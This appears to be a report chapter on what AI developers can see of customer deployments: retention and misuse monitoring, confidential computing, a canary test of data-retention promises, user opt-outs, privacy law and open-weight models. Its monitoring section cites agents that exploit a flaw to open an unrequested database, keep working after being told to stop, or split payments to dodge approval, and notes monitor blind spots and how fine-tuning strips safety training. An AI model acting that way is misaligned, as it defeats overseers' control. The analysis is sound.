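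Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* presents the change as a response to customers' objections. Anthropic had worked on the design with more than 100 customers, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-industry security group had spent months trying to settle who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could see, and when a person could look. The design therefore can't have originated with OpenAI's preview two weeks earlier, though the preview may have added pressure.

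Under EFS, a company can keep the record of its activity in its own cloud storage, under its own keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of that traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or to use stolen credentials. When they find a pattern, they create a *Safety Case*, a report that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the report and can then look up the conversations in its own records.

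Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves that company's systems. Anthropic says in its announcement that flags go directly to the customer, but it does not specify what information it receives about a Safety Case. OpenAI says more explicitly that its staff receive the category and severity.

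Customers have to turn on customer-held storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separately. If a company turns on only customer-held storage, Anthropic's reviewers may still look at flagged material.

*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that EFS entered public beta in late November. Customers can use it on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's platform is planned. The 30-day rule remains the default for every model in Anthropic's Fable and Mythos class, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November.

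Until EFS is ready for them, eligible companies can use the Fable models with ordinary ZDR for their own internal work. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says this arrangement is temporary and that the company may withdraw it. The arrangement fits awkwardly with the argument for the June rule, because Anthropic had called 30 days of storage essential for catching sophisticated attacks and then agreed to do without it for some of its most security-conscious customers. The filters that check each request still apply to them, and large regulated firms are probably less likely to attack anyone than unknown customers who sign up with a credit card. But someone using such a firm's stolen credentials would also avoid the 30-day storage, and Anthropic names stolen enterprise credentials as a reason for monitoring.

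### Monitoring comes back, but training does not

Both systems let the provider or the customer notice trouble that unfolds over days, including trouble the model causes by itself. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database its user never asked it to open. OpenAI's example is an agent that keeps going after someone has told it to stop. A company that learns of such behaviour can shut the agent down, and the provider can block the account.

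Neither system lets the developer train on the customer's transcripts. OpenAI's no-training default also applies to these customers. Under EFS, Pogorelec reports, Anthropic doesn't use the monitored text to train its models or its classifiers, so even the detector isn't trained on the attacks it catches. Suppose an agent at a bank finds a way around an access control and EFS detects it. The bank gets a Safety Case and has the full transcript in its own storage. Anthropic could use that transcript to train the next Claude not to do this, but it doesn't have it unless the bank decides to send it.

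This is an intermediate case for the argument about evolution, because somebody can intervene in the deployment, but that doesn't change the next model's weights.

The monitors also look for a fairly short list of things, including hacking, weapons research and stolen passwords. An agent that splits supplier payments to avoid a manual approval would probably set off neither system, because its behavior resembles none of these. Both systems would probably also miss useful discoveries, such as a faster way to reconcile accounts.

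### Suspicion that providers learn anyway

Many executives don't believe the contracts keep their knowledge from the developers. In July, a month after the 30-day rule began, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella warned companies that "you essentially pay for intelligence twice", first with money and then with the private knowledge that a model needs to be useful. Palantir's chief executive Alex Karp gave a similar warning. Both men had a commercial interest in the warning, since Microsoft offers its own models and cloud services, and Palantir sells software that companies can use with models from several developers.

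Some large customers acted on the worry. In September The Information reported that Nvidia, Palantir and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton had restricted their use of Anthropic's models after the retention change. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) adds that Nvidia sent sensitive work to its own models and Booz Allen barred Anthropic's models from its proprietary cybersecurity work. The Information's report appeared within days of OpenAI's statement on the Navier–Stokes drafts, which probably added to the worry.

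OpenAI and Anthropic deny training on enterprise data without permission, and Forlini reports no case in which either company broke that promise. Both companies still collect metadata, which is information about how a service is used rather than its content. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, OpenAI says it uses metadata to understand how people use its services, and Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises its usage data and doesn't train on it. Security experts told Fortune that providers could still learn how customers work and use that knowledge to improve later models.

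The customers and the providers may therefore both be right. A developer can keep every transcript out of training and still notice that insurers have started to use its model for claims handling. A competing insurer has little to fear from that observation alone, but a start-up that sells claims software might be harmed if the developer decides to build a rival product. The developer can't train a model directly on that observation, just as it can't with other usage statistics.

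The Navier–Stokes dispute showed that outsiders have no good way to check whether a developer trained on particular data. Gogia thinks Private Safety Processing has the same problem. He considers the architecture entirely feasible but hard to verify. Automated systems have to decrypt the records to compare them, and the customer has to trust OpenAI's claim that the software passes on only a category and a severity.

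### Confidential computing

One technical response is to make the provider unable to read the data. Encryption already protects a prompt while it crosses the network or is stored on disk, but in an ordinary data centre the computer has to decrypt the prompt before the model can process it. The plain text is then in the machine's memory, where an administrator with enough access can read it. *Confidential computing* prevents this with processors that encrypt a running program's memory and isolate it even from the machine's operator.

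On 16 September the Canadian developer Cohere added this protection to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate copy of Cohere's models. According to Kerner, the customer's data travels encrypted to a protected *virtual machine*, a software-defined computer that runs on Intel or AMD processors and is connected to Nvidia chips with a similar protected mode. The system decrypts the data only inside that environment, where the model reads the prompt and writes its answer. It encrypts the answer before sending it back, and only the customer has the keys to open it. Cohere says neither it nor the cloud company can see what is inside.

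The customer can check part of this through *attestation*. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures the loaded software, and Intel's verification service compares the result with values Cohere registered in advance. If someone had added a program that copied prompts, the measurement would not match. Cohere says every answer comes with a report the customer can verify. Kerner found it unclear whether the check runs for every request or only when the machine starts.

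Attestation proves that the approved software is running, but not that it is harmless. A program that quietly saved prompts would pass the check if Cohere had registered it. It therefore matters whether Cohere carries out its plan to publish all the programs that serve the model, so that independent auditors can look for anything that stores or exports data.

If the software is sound, Model Vault keeps transcripts out of training more reliably than a contract, because the developer couldn't train on them even if it changed its mind. The same mechanism that protects the customer's privacy would also prevent the developer from monitoring the transcripts from outside, so the developer would have to put any system for detecting misuse inside the protected environment.

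### The Dragos test of retention promises

*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how HD Moore of the security company Dragos and his team tested privacy promises from the outside. Between July and November 2026, they sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique fake secret, such as a web address, a password or an access key for an empty Amazon account. The team controlled the systems that would register any attempt to use a secret, so if somebody tried one, the researchers knew which prompt had leaked.

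Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that three providers were breached, prompts were stolen, and providers ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings. None of the three knew about the breaches until Dragos told them. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, reports that attackers used a couple of hundred stolen keys to make tens of thousands of requests, some within hours of the original prompt. McDaniel also reports that one AI laboratory opened secret links from about two-thirds of the prompts that carried a ZDR flag.

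A system might open a link while answering a request, which wouldn't by itself break a promise about storage. But McDaniel also describes automated visitors that returned to the planted links on a schedule, two or three days after the request, so somebody must have stored the links.

The test covered about 2,000 routes from customer to model, many of which passed through several companies. A *router* is a service that forwards a customer's request to one of many firms that run models, often the cheapest. One router sent traffic to a marketplace it hadn't disclosed, and several hundred routes ran through a system the researchers could not identify. Every company along the way could read the whole prompt, but the customer had an agreement only with the first.

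According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, OpenRouter, a large router, removed three providers from its platform on 22 November and stopped offering 125 connections as ZDR-compatible. OpenRouter said that it had notified all potentially affected customers and that attackers had not broken into its own systems.

These results are strong evidence against trusting a ZDR flag on a request that passes through a chain of resellers. They are much weaker evidence about a bank with a direct contract with OpenAI or Anthropic, since neither company is identified in the reported failures. McDaniel concludes that the flags were little more than suggestions, but his employer sells tools that stop secrets from reaching AI services and could benefit from that conclusion.

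The method detects a leak only when someone uses the planted secret. A company that saved every prompt and trained a model on them, without trying a key or opening a link, would have passed the test. The leaks Moore found are therefore a minimum, and the test can't show how many transcripts were used in training.

A leak doesn't necessarily expose the deployment to the model's developer, because a reseller that copies prompts may be the only company that gets a transcript.

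## User opt-outs and privacy law

Businesses keep their transcripts out of training by contract, but people on individual plans usually have to opt out in their settings. What the opt-out covers varies slightly by company, and most have exceptions. Privacy law sets further limits, some of which protect people who have not opted out.

### What the switches cover

OpenAI calls ChatGPT's training switch "Improve the model for everyone". According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, turning it off leaves the chat history in place. Turning it off also doesn't change the separate controls for voice mode and Codex environments, so an engineer who has done so may still be sharing a code base. People who use ChatGPT without logging in have to turn training off in each browser they use.

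OpenAI may train on a person's Daybreak sessions even if that person has opted out. Daybreak is one of its Trusted Access programmes, which support more sensitive work than ordinary accounts do. OpenAI says this training helps strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. It has therefore kept access to some of the consumer sessions where its models' capabilities give it most reason to worry.

Gemini users who opt out of training lose some features. The "Keep activity" setting controls whether Google may train on a person's chats. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a user who turns it off can't connect Gemini to Google Workspace or give it tasks that need a remote browser or computer. Anyone who wants these agent features has to let Google train on the sessions.

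Google also makes anonymised data from chats to improve its services, and users can't turn this off. It doesn't say whether the data preserve the steps of a conversation. If they do, a model could still learn from them. But Google promises that once users opt out, it won't use their future chats to improve its AI models unless they send feedback, so the anonymised data may be little more than statistics.

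A Stanford study of six developers found that all of them trained on users' conversations by default, according to *Fast Company warns users to opt out of AI chatbots* (2026). Microsoft has since released a new version of its Copilot app, available since 18 August 2026, in which it doesn't use prompts, responses, uploaded files or feedback to train its *foundation models*, the large general models behind the product. The new app's list of privacy controls has no training switch. Microsoft still trains by default on the chats of adults who haven't updated from the older app.

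xAI offers an "Improve the model" setting for Grok, but in some regions outside the EU and the UK, people who use Grok without logging in cannot opt out of training (xAI, 2025). Meta offers even less choice in some places. PolitiFact found in November 2025 that people who used Meta's chatbot could not opt out of training.

The table compares the assistants that have a consumer setting with the new Copilot app.

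| Assistant | If the user does nothing | Temporary or private chats | Feedback after opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI may train | No training; OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation |
| Claude | The user has to choose | No training | Anthropic may train on the whole conversation and keeps it for up to five years |
| Gemini | Google may train | No training; Google keeps them for 72 hours | Google may train on the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats |
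| Grok | xAI may train | No training; xAI normally deletes them within 30 days | xAI may train on the feedback |
| Copilot, new app | No training of foundation models | No separate rule needed | No training of foundation models |

A temporary chat in ChatGPT stays out of training only while it remains temporary. If the user saves it, it becomes an ordinary chat and the account's training setting applies.

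The feedback exception can reveal more than people expect. Suppose someone who has opted out of training on Gemini discusses a tax problem in the morning and clicks the thumbs-down on a bad recipe that evening. Google collects the last 24 hours of chats as context for the feedback, including the tax discussion, any uploaded files and any data from connected apps. It may use all of this to develop its models, and it keeps the reviewed material for up to three years, disconnected from the person's account.

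### Anthropic's change in 2025

Anthropic used to be an exception among the large developers. *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025) reported that the company did not train on consumers' chats before August 2025. On 28 August it began asking consumers for permission to do so, with a deadline of 28 September that it later moved to 8 October. After the deadline, people had to accept or refuse before they could continue using Claude.

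*Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* described a pop-up that formally gave users a choice about whether their chats would be used for training. It had a large black "Accept" button and, in smaller print underneath, a training switch already set to "On", so anyone who clicked the button without reading further had agreed to training.

Anthropic said that keeping the sessions that users allow it to train on for five years would support model development and safety work. A session from 2026 can therefore be used to train a model in 2030, unless the user deletes it first. Chats from 2024 were excluded from training unless the user reopened them.

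Even when a user agrees to training, Anthropic excludes incognito chats and the raw content that Claude fetches through connectors, such as a file in Google Drive, according to its article *Is my data used for model training?* The training data may therefore include Claude's decision to change a spreadsheet but not the spreadsheet that prompted it. If the user pastes text from the file into the chat, Anthropic may train on that text.

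### How many people opt out

No major developer has published the share of users who turn training off. Research on other privacy choices suggests that the share depends heavily on how the company asks.

*Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 2002) describes an experiment in which people filled in an online health survey and then decided whether researchers could contact them about more surveys. About 48 per cent agreed when they had to tick a box to agree, while about 96 per cent ended up agreeing when they had to tick a box to refuse. The question was the same, so roughly half the participants seem to have accepted the default.

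Outside the laboratory, refusal can be even rarer. In *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du studied an American scheme that let people opt out of personalised advertising by clicking a small icon. Only 0.23 per cent of the advertisements shown went to users who had opted out. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject all" button from the first page of a cookie pop-up raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, although their experiment had only 40 participants.

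These results make it likely that most people leave training on where it is the default, but they can't show what share of chatbot users do. People tell ChatGPT things they would never tell an advertising network, so they should be more willing to look for the opt-out setting. Press coverage and pop-ups like Anthropic's also make the choice much more visible than a small icon in the corner of an advertisement.

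### What European law requires

In the EU, a developer that trains on chats has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because chats contain a lot of *personal data*, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Every use of personal data needs a legal basis, which for training is usually either consent or *legitimate interests*. A company that relies on legitimate interests can start training without first getting consent if it has a lawful aim and needs the data to achieve it, and if the person's own interests don't outweigh that aim.

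Google relies on legitimate interests to improve its models with typed chats, and it trains on them unless the user objects. It relies on consent for audio and for recordings from Gemini Live, its spoken mode, and leaves these out of training until the user agrees.

The GDPR also bars a company that collected data for one stated purpose from later using it for an incompatible one. If a developer collected chats only to answer people's questions, it would have trouble justifying training on them several years later. Google avoids this problem by naming model improvement as a purpose from the start. Anthropic avoided it by limiting its 2025 change to new and resumed sessions.

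People also have a right to object when a company relies on legitimate interests to process their data, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. For example, Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would train AI in Europe on adults' public posts and people's conversations with Meta AI, and that people could object. Fortune (2025) reported that training would start on 27 May and exclude private WhatsApp messages.

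*Missed the meta AI deadline?*, a guide from the German university RPTU, warned that anyone who objected to Meta's AI training after 26 May could protect only later posts. Once a developer has trained a model on someone's words, it can't simply find those words in the model's weights and delete them. Anthropic tells its users that their rights to object and to have data deleted are limited, and that applying such requests to a training dataset is complex.

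### Opinion 28/2024 and the main cases

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, addressed AI training in Opinion 28/2024, a response to three questions from the Irish regulator.

The first question was whether a trained model is anonymous, in which case the GDPR would no longer apply to it. The board answered that this depends on the model. A developer has to show that the chance of extracting personal data about the people in the training set is insignificant, whether someone attacks the model directly or asks it questions. Removing email addresses before training doesn't prove this, because a model might still repeat a distinctive story that identifies the person who told it.

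On the second question, the board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training, case by case. It said regulators should consider what people could reasonably expect when they provided the data, and whether the developer reduced the harm, for example by letting people object before training began.

The last question concerned a model that a developer had trained unlawfully. The board said regulators may impose fines or order the developer to delete data and, in serious cases, the model. Deleting the model would also remove what it had learned from people who were willing to share their chats.

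Before the opinion, in March 2023, the Italian regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data for training. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after giving Europeans a form for objecting to training. The same week, OpenAI introduced a switch that let users everywhere keep new chats out of training, although at first they lost their chat history if they used it. Italy's pressure probably hastened the introduction of the switch.

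In August 2024 the Irish regulator took the social network X to court over Grok. X agreed to stop training on posts it had collected from Europeans between 7 May and 1 August of that year, and later made the promise permanent. A consumer group asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to block Meta's training, and on 23 May 2025 the court refused, finding after a preliminary examination that Meta could rely on legitimate interests.

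The X and Meta cases concerned public posts, so they are an uncertain guide to chats. People usually regard chats as private and often include details in them about their health, politics or sex lives. The GDPR protects such details more strictly, and a legitimate interest alone isn't enough to justify using them.

The European Commission proposed changing some of these rules in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its draft would state in the GDPR that developers may rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI systems. People would get an unconditional right to object, and developers would get a limited exemption for sensitive details left in their data despite efforts to remove them. The Parliament and the national governments can alter the draft, and must agree on a text before it becomes law. The sentence on legitimate interests would change less than it might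 appear, because the board had already accepted that basis in principle. The exemption probably matters more for chats, because no filter catches every sensitive detail.

### Where consent comes first

The United States has no general federal privacy law that covers consumers' chats, but it does have rules for particular kinds of data. HIPAA, a 1996 health law, binds hospitals, doctors, insurers and the firms that handle records for them. An AI supplier working for a hospital can't normally train a general model on identifiable patient records unless the patients authorise it. But HIPAA generally doesn't apply when a patient types their symptoms into a consumer chatbot. OpenAI may train on consumer ChatGPT conversations by default, but not on a doctor's conversations in a ChatGPT for Healthcare workspace.

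Children under 13 have stronger protection. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services that are aimed at children, or that know a user is a child, to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tightened its rules in 2025. A service now needs a parent's separate consent to give a child's data to another company to train AI, because the FTC doesn't consider such training integral to the service.

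Teenagers fall outside the act, so their treatment depends more on company policy. Microsoft excludes signed-in users under 18 from training in the older Copilot app, while OpenAI lets the parent or guardian of a linked teen account manage the setting.

The FTC has also made companies delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models built with users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built with data collected unlawfully from children. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million in 2023 after the government accused it of keeping children's Alexa recordings and using them to improve its speech recognition. It also had to stop improving its products with recordings it should have deleted. Everalbum's models were far cheaper to replace than a leading language model would be, so it is unclear how willing a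 regulator would be to order the deletion of one.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a stricter rule for AI companions, covering services that imitate a human personality and form emotional relationships with users. The draft would bar providers from training on users' interactions unless the law allowed it or the user gave separate consent. For a minor, a guardian would have to consent. If people respond as they did in the 2002 survey experiment, a rule like this could remove about half of the conversations from training, even if nobody objects strongly.

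Sometimes a company excludes a whole country from training. Microsoft doesn't train on older Copilot chats in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam, and promises to expand gradually to comply with local privacy laws. It previously excluded the European Economic Area too, promising no training there "until further notice". The area is no longer on the list, so a country's exclusion can end without its users doing anything.

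### The order to keep deleted chats

On 13 May 2025 a federal magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The *New York Times* was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted records of what ChatGPT had written.

The order covered Free, Plus and Pro users and ordinary API customers, but not those with zero data retention. OpenAI normally removed deleted and temporary chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy promises. It stored the records in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open, and told users that its training policies had not changed.

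OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The court later ordered the company to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations. Lawyers and their experts could therefore examine chats from people who had turned training off. The earlier preservation order gave OpenAI no right to train on those chats, but it required the company to keep them for several months while users thought they were gone.

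### Who is missing from the data

Users who ask about a divorce or an illness have more reason to opt out of training than users who want a limerick. Privacy laws have a similar effect because they give special protection to the data of children and patients. The transcripts left for training are therefore a skewed sample of how people use a model.

The effect can be large even if few people opt out. The table uses invented numbers for a million sessions, 100,000 of which concern health.

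| Kind of session | All sessions | Left after opt-outs | Share with a serious mistake | Mistakes in all sessions | Mistakes left in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stigmatised illness | 20,000 | 4,000 | 6% | 1,200 | 240 |
| Other health questions | 80,000 | 56,000 | 1% | 800 | 560 |
| Everything else | 900,000 | 855,000 | Not counted | – | – |

Only 8.5 per cent of all sessions are missing, but the share is 40 per cent for health sessions and 80 per cent for those about stigmatised illnesses. Across all health sessions, the model makes a serious mistake 2 per cent of the time (2,000 in 100,000). In the health sessions that remain, the rate is about 1.3 per cent (800 in 60,000), so a developer relying on them would underestimate the rate of serious mistakes by a third. Collecting ten times as many sessions in the same way would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

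The developer could correct part of this by giving the remaining health sessions more weight in training. It still processes the chats of people who have opted out, so it may know from usage statistics that a tenth of all sessions concern health. But if it treats all health sessions as one group, the estimated mistake rate stays at 1.3 per cent, because sessions about stigmatised illnesses are still too rare within that group. The developer would have to know that these sessions differ from other health sessions, and the missing transcripts are the best evidence of that.

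Feedback buttons also skew the data, because users who have opted out contribute only the conversations they rate, which are probably better or worse than usual. Google doesn't let users who opt out give Gemini tasks that need a remote browser or computer, so those tasks may make up a larger share of the data Google can use than of Gemini use overall.

Like the 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, a later OpenAI dataset of 1.8 million conversations excludes users who opted out of training. It also excludes users who gave an age under 18 and conversations that users deleted. Outside researchers can't use it to find out how the excluded users differ from the rest.

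Weighting can't help when a group is absent from the data. If a developer excludes every child's chats, it has no examples to count more heavily. It can ask adults to write as children would, or have a model generate the conversations, but then it trains on guesses about what children would ask.

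## Open-weight models and agent software run by other companies

Contracts and privacy settings limit what a developer may do with text that its servers process. When someone runs an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, the text doesn't have to reach the developer's servers at all. When another company's agent software uses a model on the developer's servers, the developer processes the requests, but the other company holds the rest of the session, including much of the evidence about whether the work was any good.

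### What the developer of an open-weight model can see

A downloaded model is a set of files of numbers, called weights. The operator loads the files into a separate program that does the arithmetic, often one that the model's developer didn't write. The weights can't send data anywhere themselves. If the model generates a request to open a web page, the harness, which is the software that carries out the model's actions, sends that request to the website. A hospital could run the model for years on a computer with no internet connection without the developer knowing.

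Zhang (2026) writes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer's control over a model ends when it publicly releases the weights. Until then, the developer can update safety filters, cut off users, monitor how people use the model or shut it down. Afterwards, it can do none of these things with the released copies. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days but had no way to recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

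The developer still has a few ways to learn about use, and the best is its own hosted service. A company can publish a model's weights and also sell access through an API, where it processes requests just as the developer of a closed model does. If it delays releasing the weights, all use goes through channels it controls until then. The Chinese developer Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Z.AI first gave the model to selected security partners for testing, then opened it to other users and API customers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

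Customers who use the developer's hosted model are a poor sample of its other users. Tse and colleagues count privacy and offline use among the benefits of open weights, so people with sensitive data are especially likely to run the model themselves. Opt-outs produce the same bias, but here the developer also lacks usage statistics for the missing group.

Developers can also examine derivatives, the modified versions of a model that people upload to sites such as Hugging Face. A derivative can show what somebody wanted the model to do. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. But an uploaded file doesn't show whether anyone used it, or for what, and a company whose modified version gives it an advantage has reason not to upload it.

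Download counts are an even weaker measure of use. An automated system that downloads a new copy every time it starts could add a thousand downloads without doing any useful work, while a company could download the model once and serve a million people with it. Copies that people pass to each other don't appear in the count.

Tse and colleagues also suggest that developers look for indirect signals by studying how people abuse similar closed models or by exchanging incident reports with other companies. They concede that such signals don't restore the visibility developers have lost, though they may reveal kinds of misuse. These methods are much less likely to reveal ordinary learning, because people don't file incident reports about useful discoveries.

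### Watermarks and fingerprints

Researchers have developed several ways to recognise a model or its output. A *watermark* in generated text usually slightly alters the choice of words. In one well-known design, the software uses a secret key to select half the vocabulary at each step, and makes the model slightly more likely to pick a token from that half. An unwatermarked passage of 200 tokens would contain about 100 of these selected tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A passage with 140 is more than five standard deviations above the average, so anyone with the key can be confident that it came from the watermarked model.

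This works well when the developer runs the model. An operator running open weights can turn it off, because the nudging happens in the program that runs the model, not in the weights.

Developers can instead put a watermark in the weights that identifies the model. They might train the model to give a peculiar answer to a secret prompt, or add a faint pattern of noise to the weights. But operators often change the weights for ordinary reasons. They *quantise* a model (store its weights less precisely to save memory) or merge it with another model. Casper and colleagues cite tests in which such changes made watermarks undetectable. Some watermarks are harder to remove but still don't survive *distillation*, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's outputs.

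Researchers can also test whether one model descends from another by comparing their weights. Checking a single pair takes little compute, but mapping the family tree of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Existing methods also have trouble with models that have several parents.

Better versions of these techniques would help to enforce licences and trace harmful models, but they would do little for training. Even if a perfect fingerprint showed a developer that a bank's agent ran on its model, the developer still wouldn't know what the agent had done last week or what was in its notes. Checking for a mark also requires access to the model or its output, and outsiders have neither when the agent is internal to the bank.

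Few developers seem to be trying to trace their open-weight models after release, or at least few write about it. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025 and found no mention of methods for doing so.

### Operators can change the weights

An operator that has the weights can train them further, which is called *fine-tuning*. The operator can then use its agent's experience to update the weights as well as to write saved notes, without the developer knowing.

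A popular shortcut for fine-tuning, called LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. A model's weights form large grids, and a typical one might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA trains two smaller grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. The software multiplies them to get a correction the same size as the original grid, then adds it to the original. The operator trains only 65,536 numbers, 1/256 of the total. Tse and colleagues expect a skilled developer to manage this sort of fine-tuning on a single machine with public tools, though the largest models take considerably more computing power and expertise.

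Suppose the firm whose agent split its supplier payments ran an open-weight model and fine-tuned it on the sessions that finished fastest. Fine-tuning would move the payment-splitting trick from the agent's notes into the model's weights. Deleting the notes would then no longer remove the trick, and nobody could find it by reading a file.

Gains stored in weights are in one respect more fragile than notes, because a LoRA correction fits only the model it was trained for. When a better base model comes out, the firm has to repeat the fine-tuning with its saved sessions or stay with the old model. If it stays, it misses any improvement the developer made to the new version's behaviour. A company that serves its own model can replace it for everyone at once, whereas an open-weight update helps only those who install it, as Tse and colleagues point out.

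Fine-tuning can also undo what the developer taught the model, sometimes by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's safety training. According to Casper and colleagues, a few dozen steps of deliberately hostile fine-tuning have consistently been enough to reverse the standard methods, and the most resistant methods have lasted several hundred steps when outsiders tested them. Even thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

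Removing dangerous material from the training data before pre-training gives better protection, since an operator can't restore knowledge the model never had. But the studies Casper and colleagues review suggest that this works for whole fields of science and not for simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. A developer may therefore be able to keep a model's knowledge of virology fairly limited after release, but it has no comparably durable way to keep the model following approval rules.

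Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. That deserves some weight, but Z.AI has a commercial interest in open releases, and developers who can't see how people use their models can't easily collect the evidence. A better reason to doubt that open weights leave models unsupervised is that the operator can read every transcript and can retrain the model or turn it off. However, operators may not do so, and most know far less than the developer about what to look for.

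### What a third-party coding agent sends to the developer

When the harness belongs to one company and the model to another, each of them gets a different part of the record.

A programmer at an insurance company might use a coding agent from an independent firm. The agent calls a closed model through the model developer's API. Some customers' invoices show the wrong date, and the programmer asks the agent to find out why.

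The harness puts together the first request. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), in Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, this request includes the standing instructions, a description of the available tools, information about recent files, earlier user messages, and the task. In this example, the harness also adds a saved note about the invoice code from an earlier session. All of this goes to the model's developer as text.

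The model responds with a tool call to search the code for the function that sets the date. The harness runs the search on the programmer's machine and sends the result back to the model in the next request. The model then reads a file, edits it and runs the tests, one of which fails. The harness sends back the error message, the model edits the file again, and the tests pass. The model writes a short explanation of the fix, after which the developer's servers have no further part in the session.

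But the harness has been running four attempts at once, three with this model and one with a competitor's. All four pass the tests. The programmer reads the results, keeps the second attempt, corrects two lines by hand and adds it to the company's code. That night a larger set of tests finds a mistake involving customers in New Zealand, and a colleague fixes it in the morning. The harness saves a note for future sessions to use the customer's time zone instead of the server's.

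| Part of the record | Does it reach the model's developer? | Who else has it |
|---|---|---|
| The task and the standing instructions | Yes | Tool maker and customer |
| Files and test results that the agent read | Yes, as far as the harness passes on the text | Tool maker and customer |
| The edits the model proposed | Yes | Tool maker and customer |
| The competitor's attempt | No | Tool maker, customer and the competitor |
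| Which attempt the programmer kept | No | Tool maker and customer |
| The two lines corrected by hand | Only if a later request includes the file | Customer, and the tool maker if its editor records changes |
| The overnight test result | Only if someone gives it to the agent | Customer |
| The new note | Only when a later session loads it | Whoever stores the agent's notes |

A company can intercept the network traffic from its own machines to check what data coding tools send and to whom. For *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, the network security firm Chaser Systems did this with seven coding tools. Traffic analysis can't show what the recipients do with the data.

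In this example, the developer wouldn't train on this data by default, because the requests came through a business API. Even if the customer opted in, the developer would get three long transcripts full of useful detail, all ending in success, and would have no direct way of knowing that the programmer had thrown two of them away. It might not even recognise that the three belonged together, since they would have arrived as separate requests mixed in with everyone else's.

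### The missing success signal

Reinforcement learning depends on comparing better attempts with worse ones. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a common method, in which the model tries the same problem several times and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group. In a simple version, the training program pushes the model towards or away from attempt *i* in proportion to

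A*ᵢ* = r*ᵢ* − r̄

where r*ᵢ* is the reward for that attempt and r̄ is the group's average.

Suppose someone who knew the outcome gave the second attempt a reward of 1 and the two rejected ones 0. The average is 1/3, so the values of A are −1/3, +2/3 and −1/3. Training makes the second approach more likely and the other two less likely. The model's developer knows only that each attempt passed its tests. If it gives each a reward of 1, the average is 1, every A is 0, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The developer could instead train the model to imitate all three transcripts, but then two-thirds of the examples would be work the programmer rejected.

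The developer still receives some evidence of whether the model succeeded. When a test fails mid-session, the harness passes the result to the model, so it reaches the developer. If the user types "that's still wrong", the complaint arrives with the next request. Silence is harder to interpret, because users stop sending requests both when they are satisfied and when they give up and fix the problem by hand.

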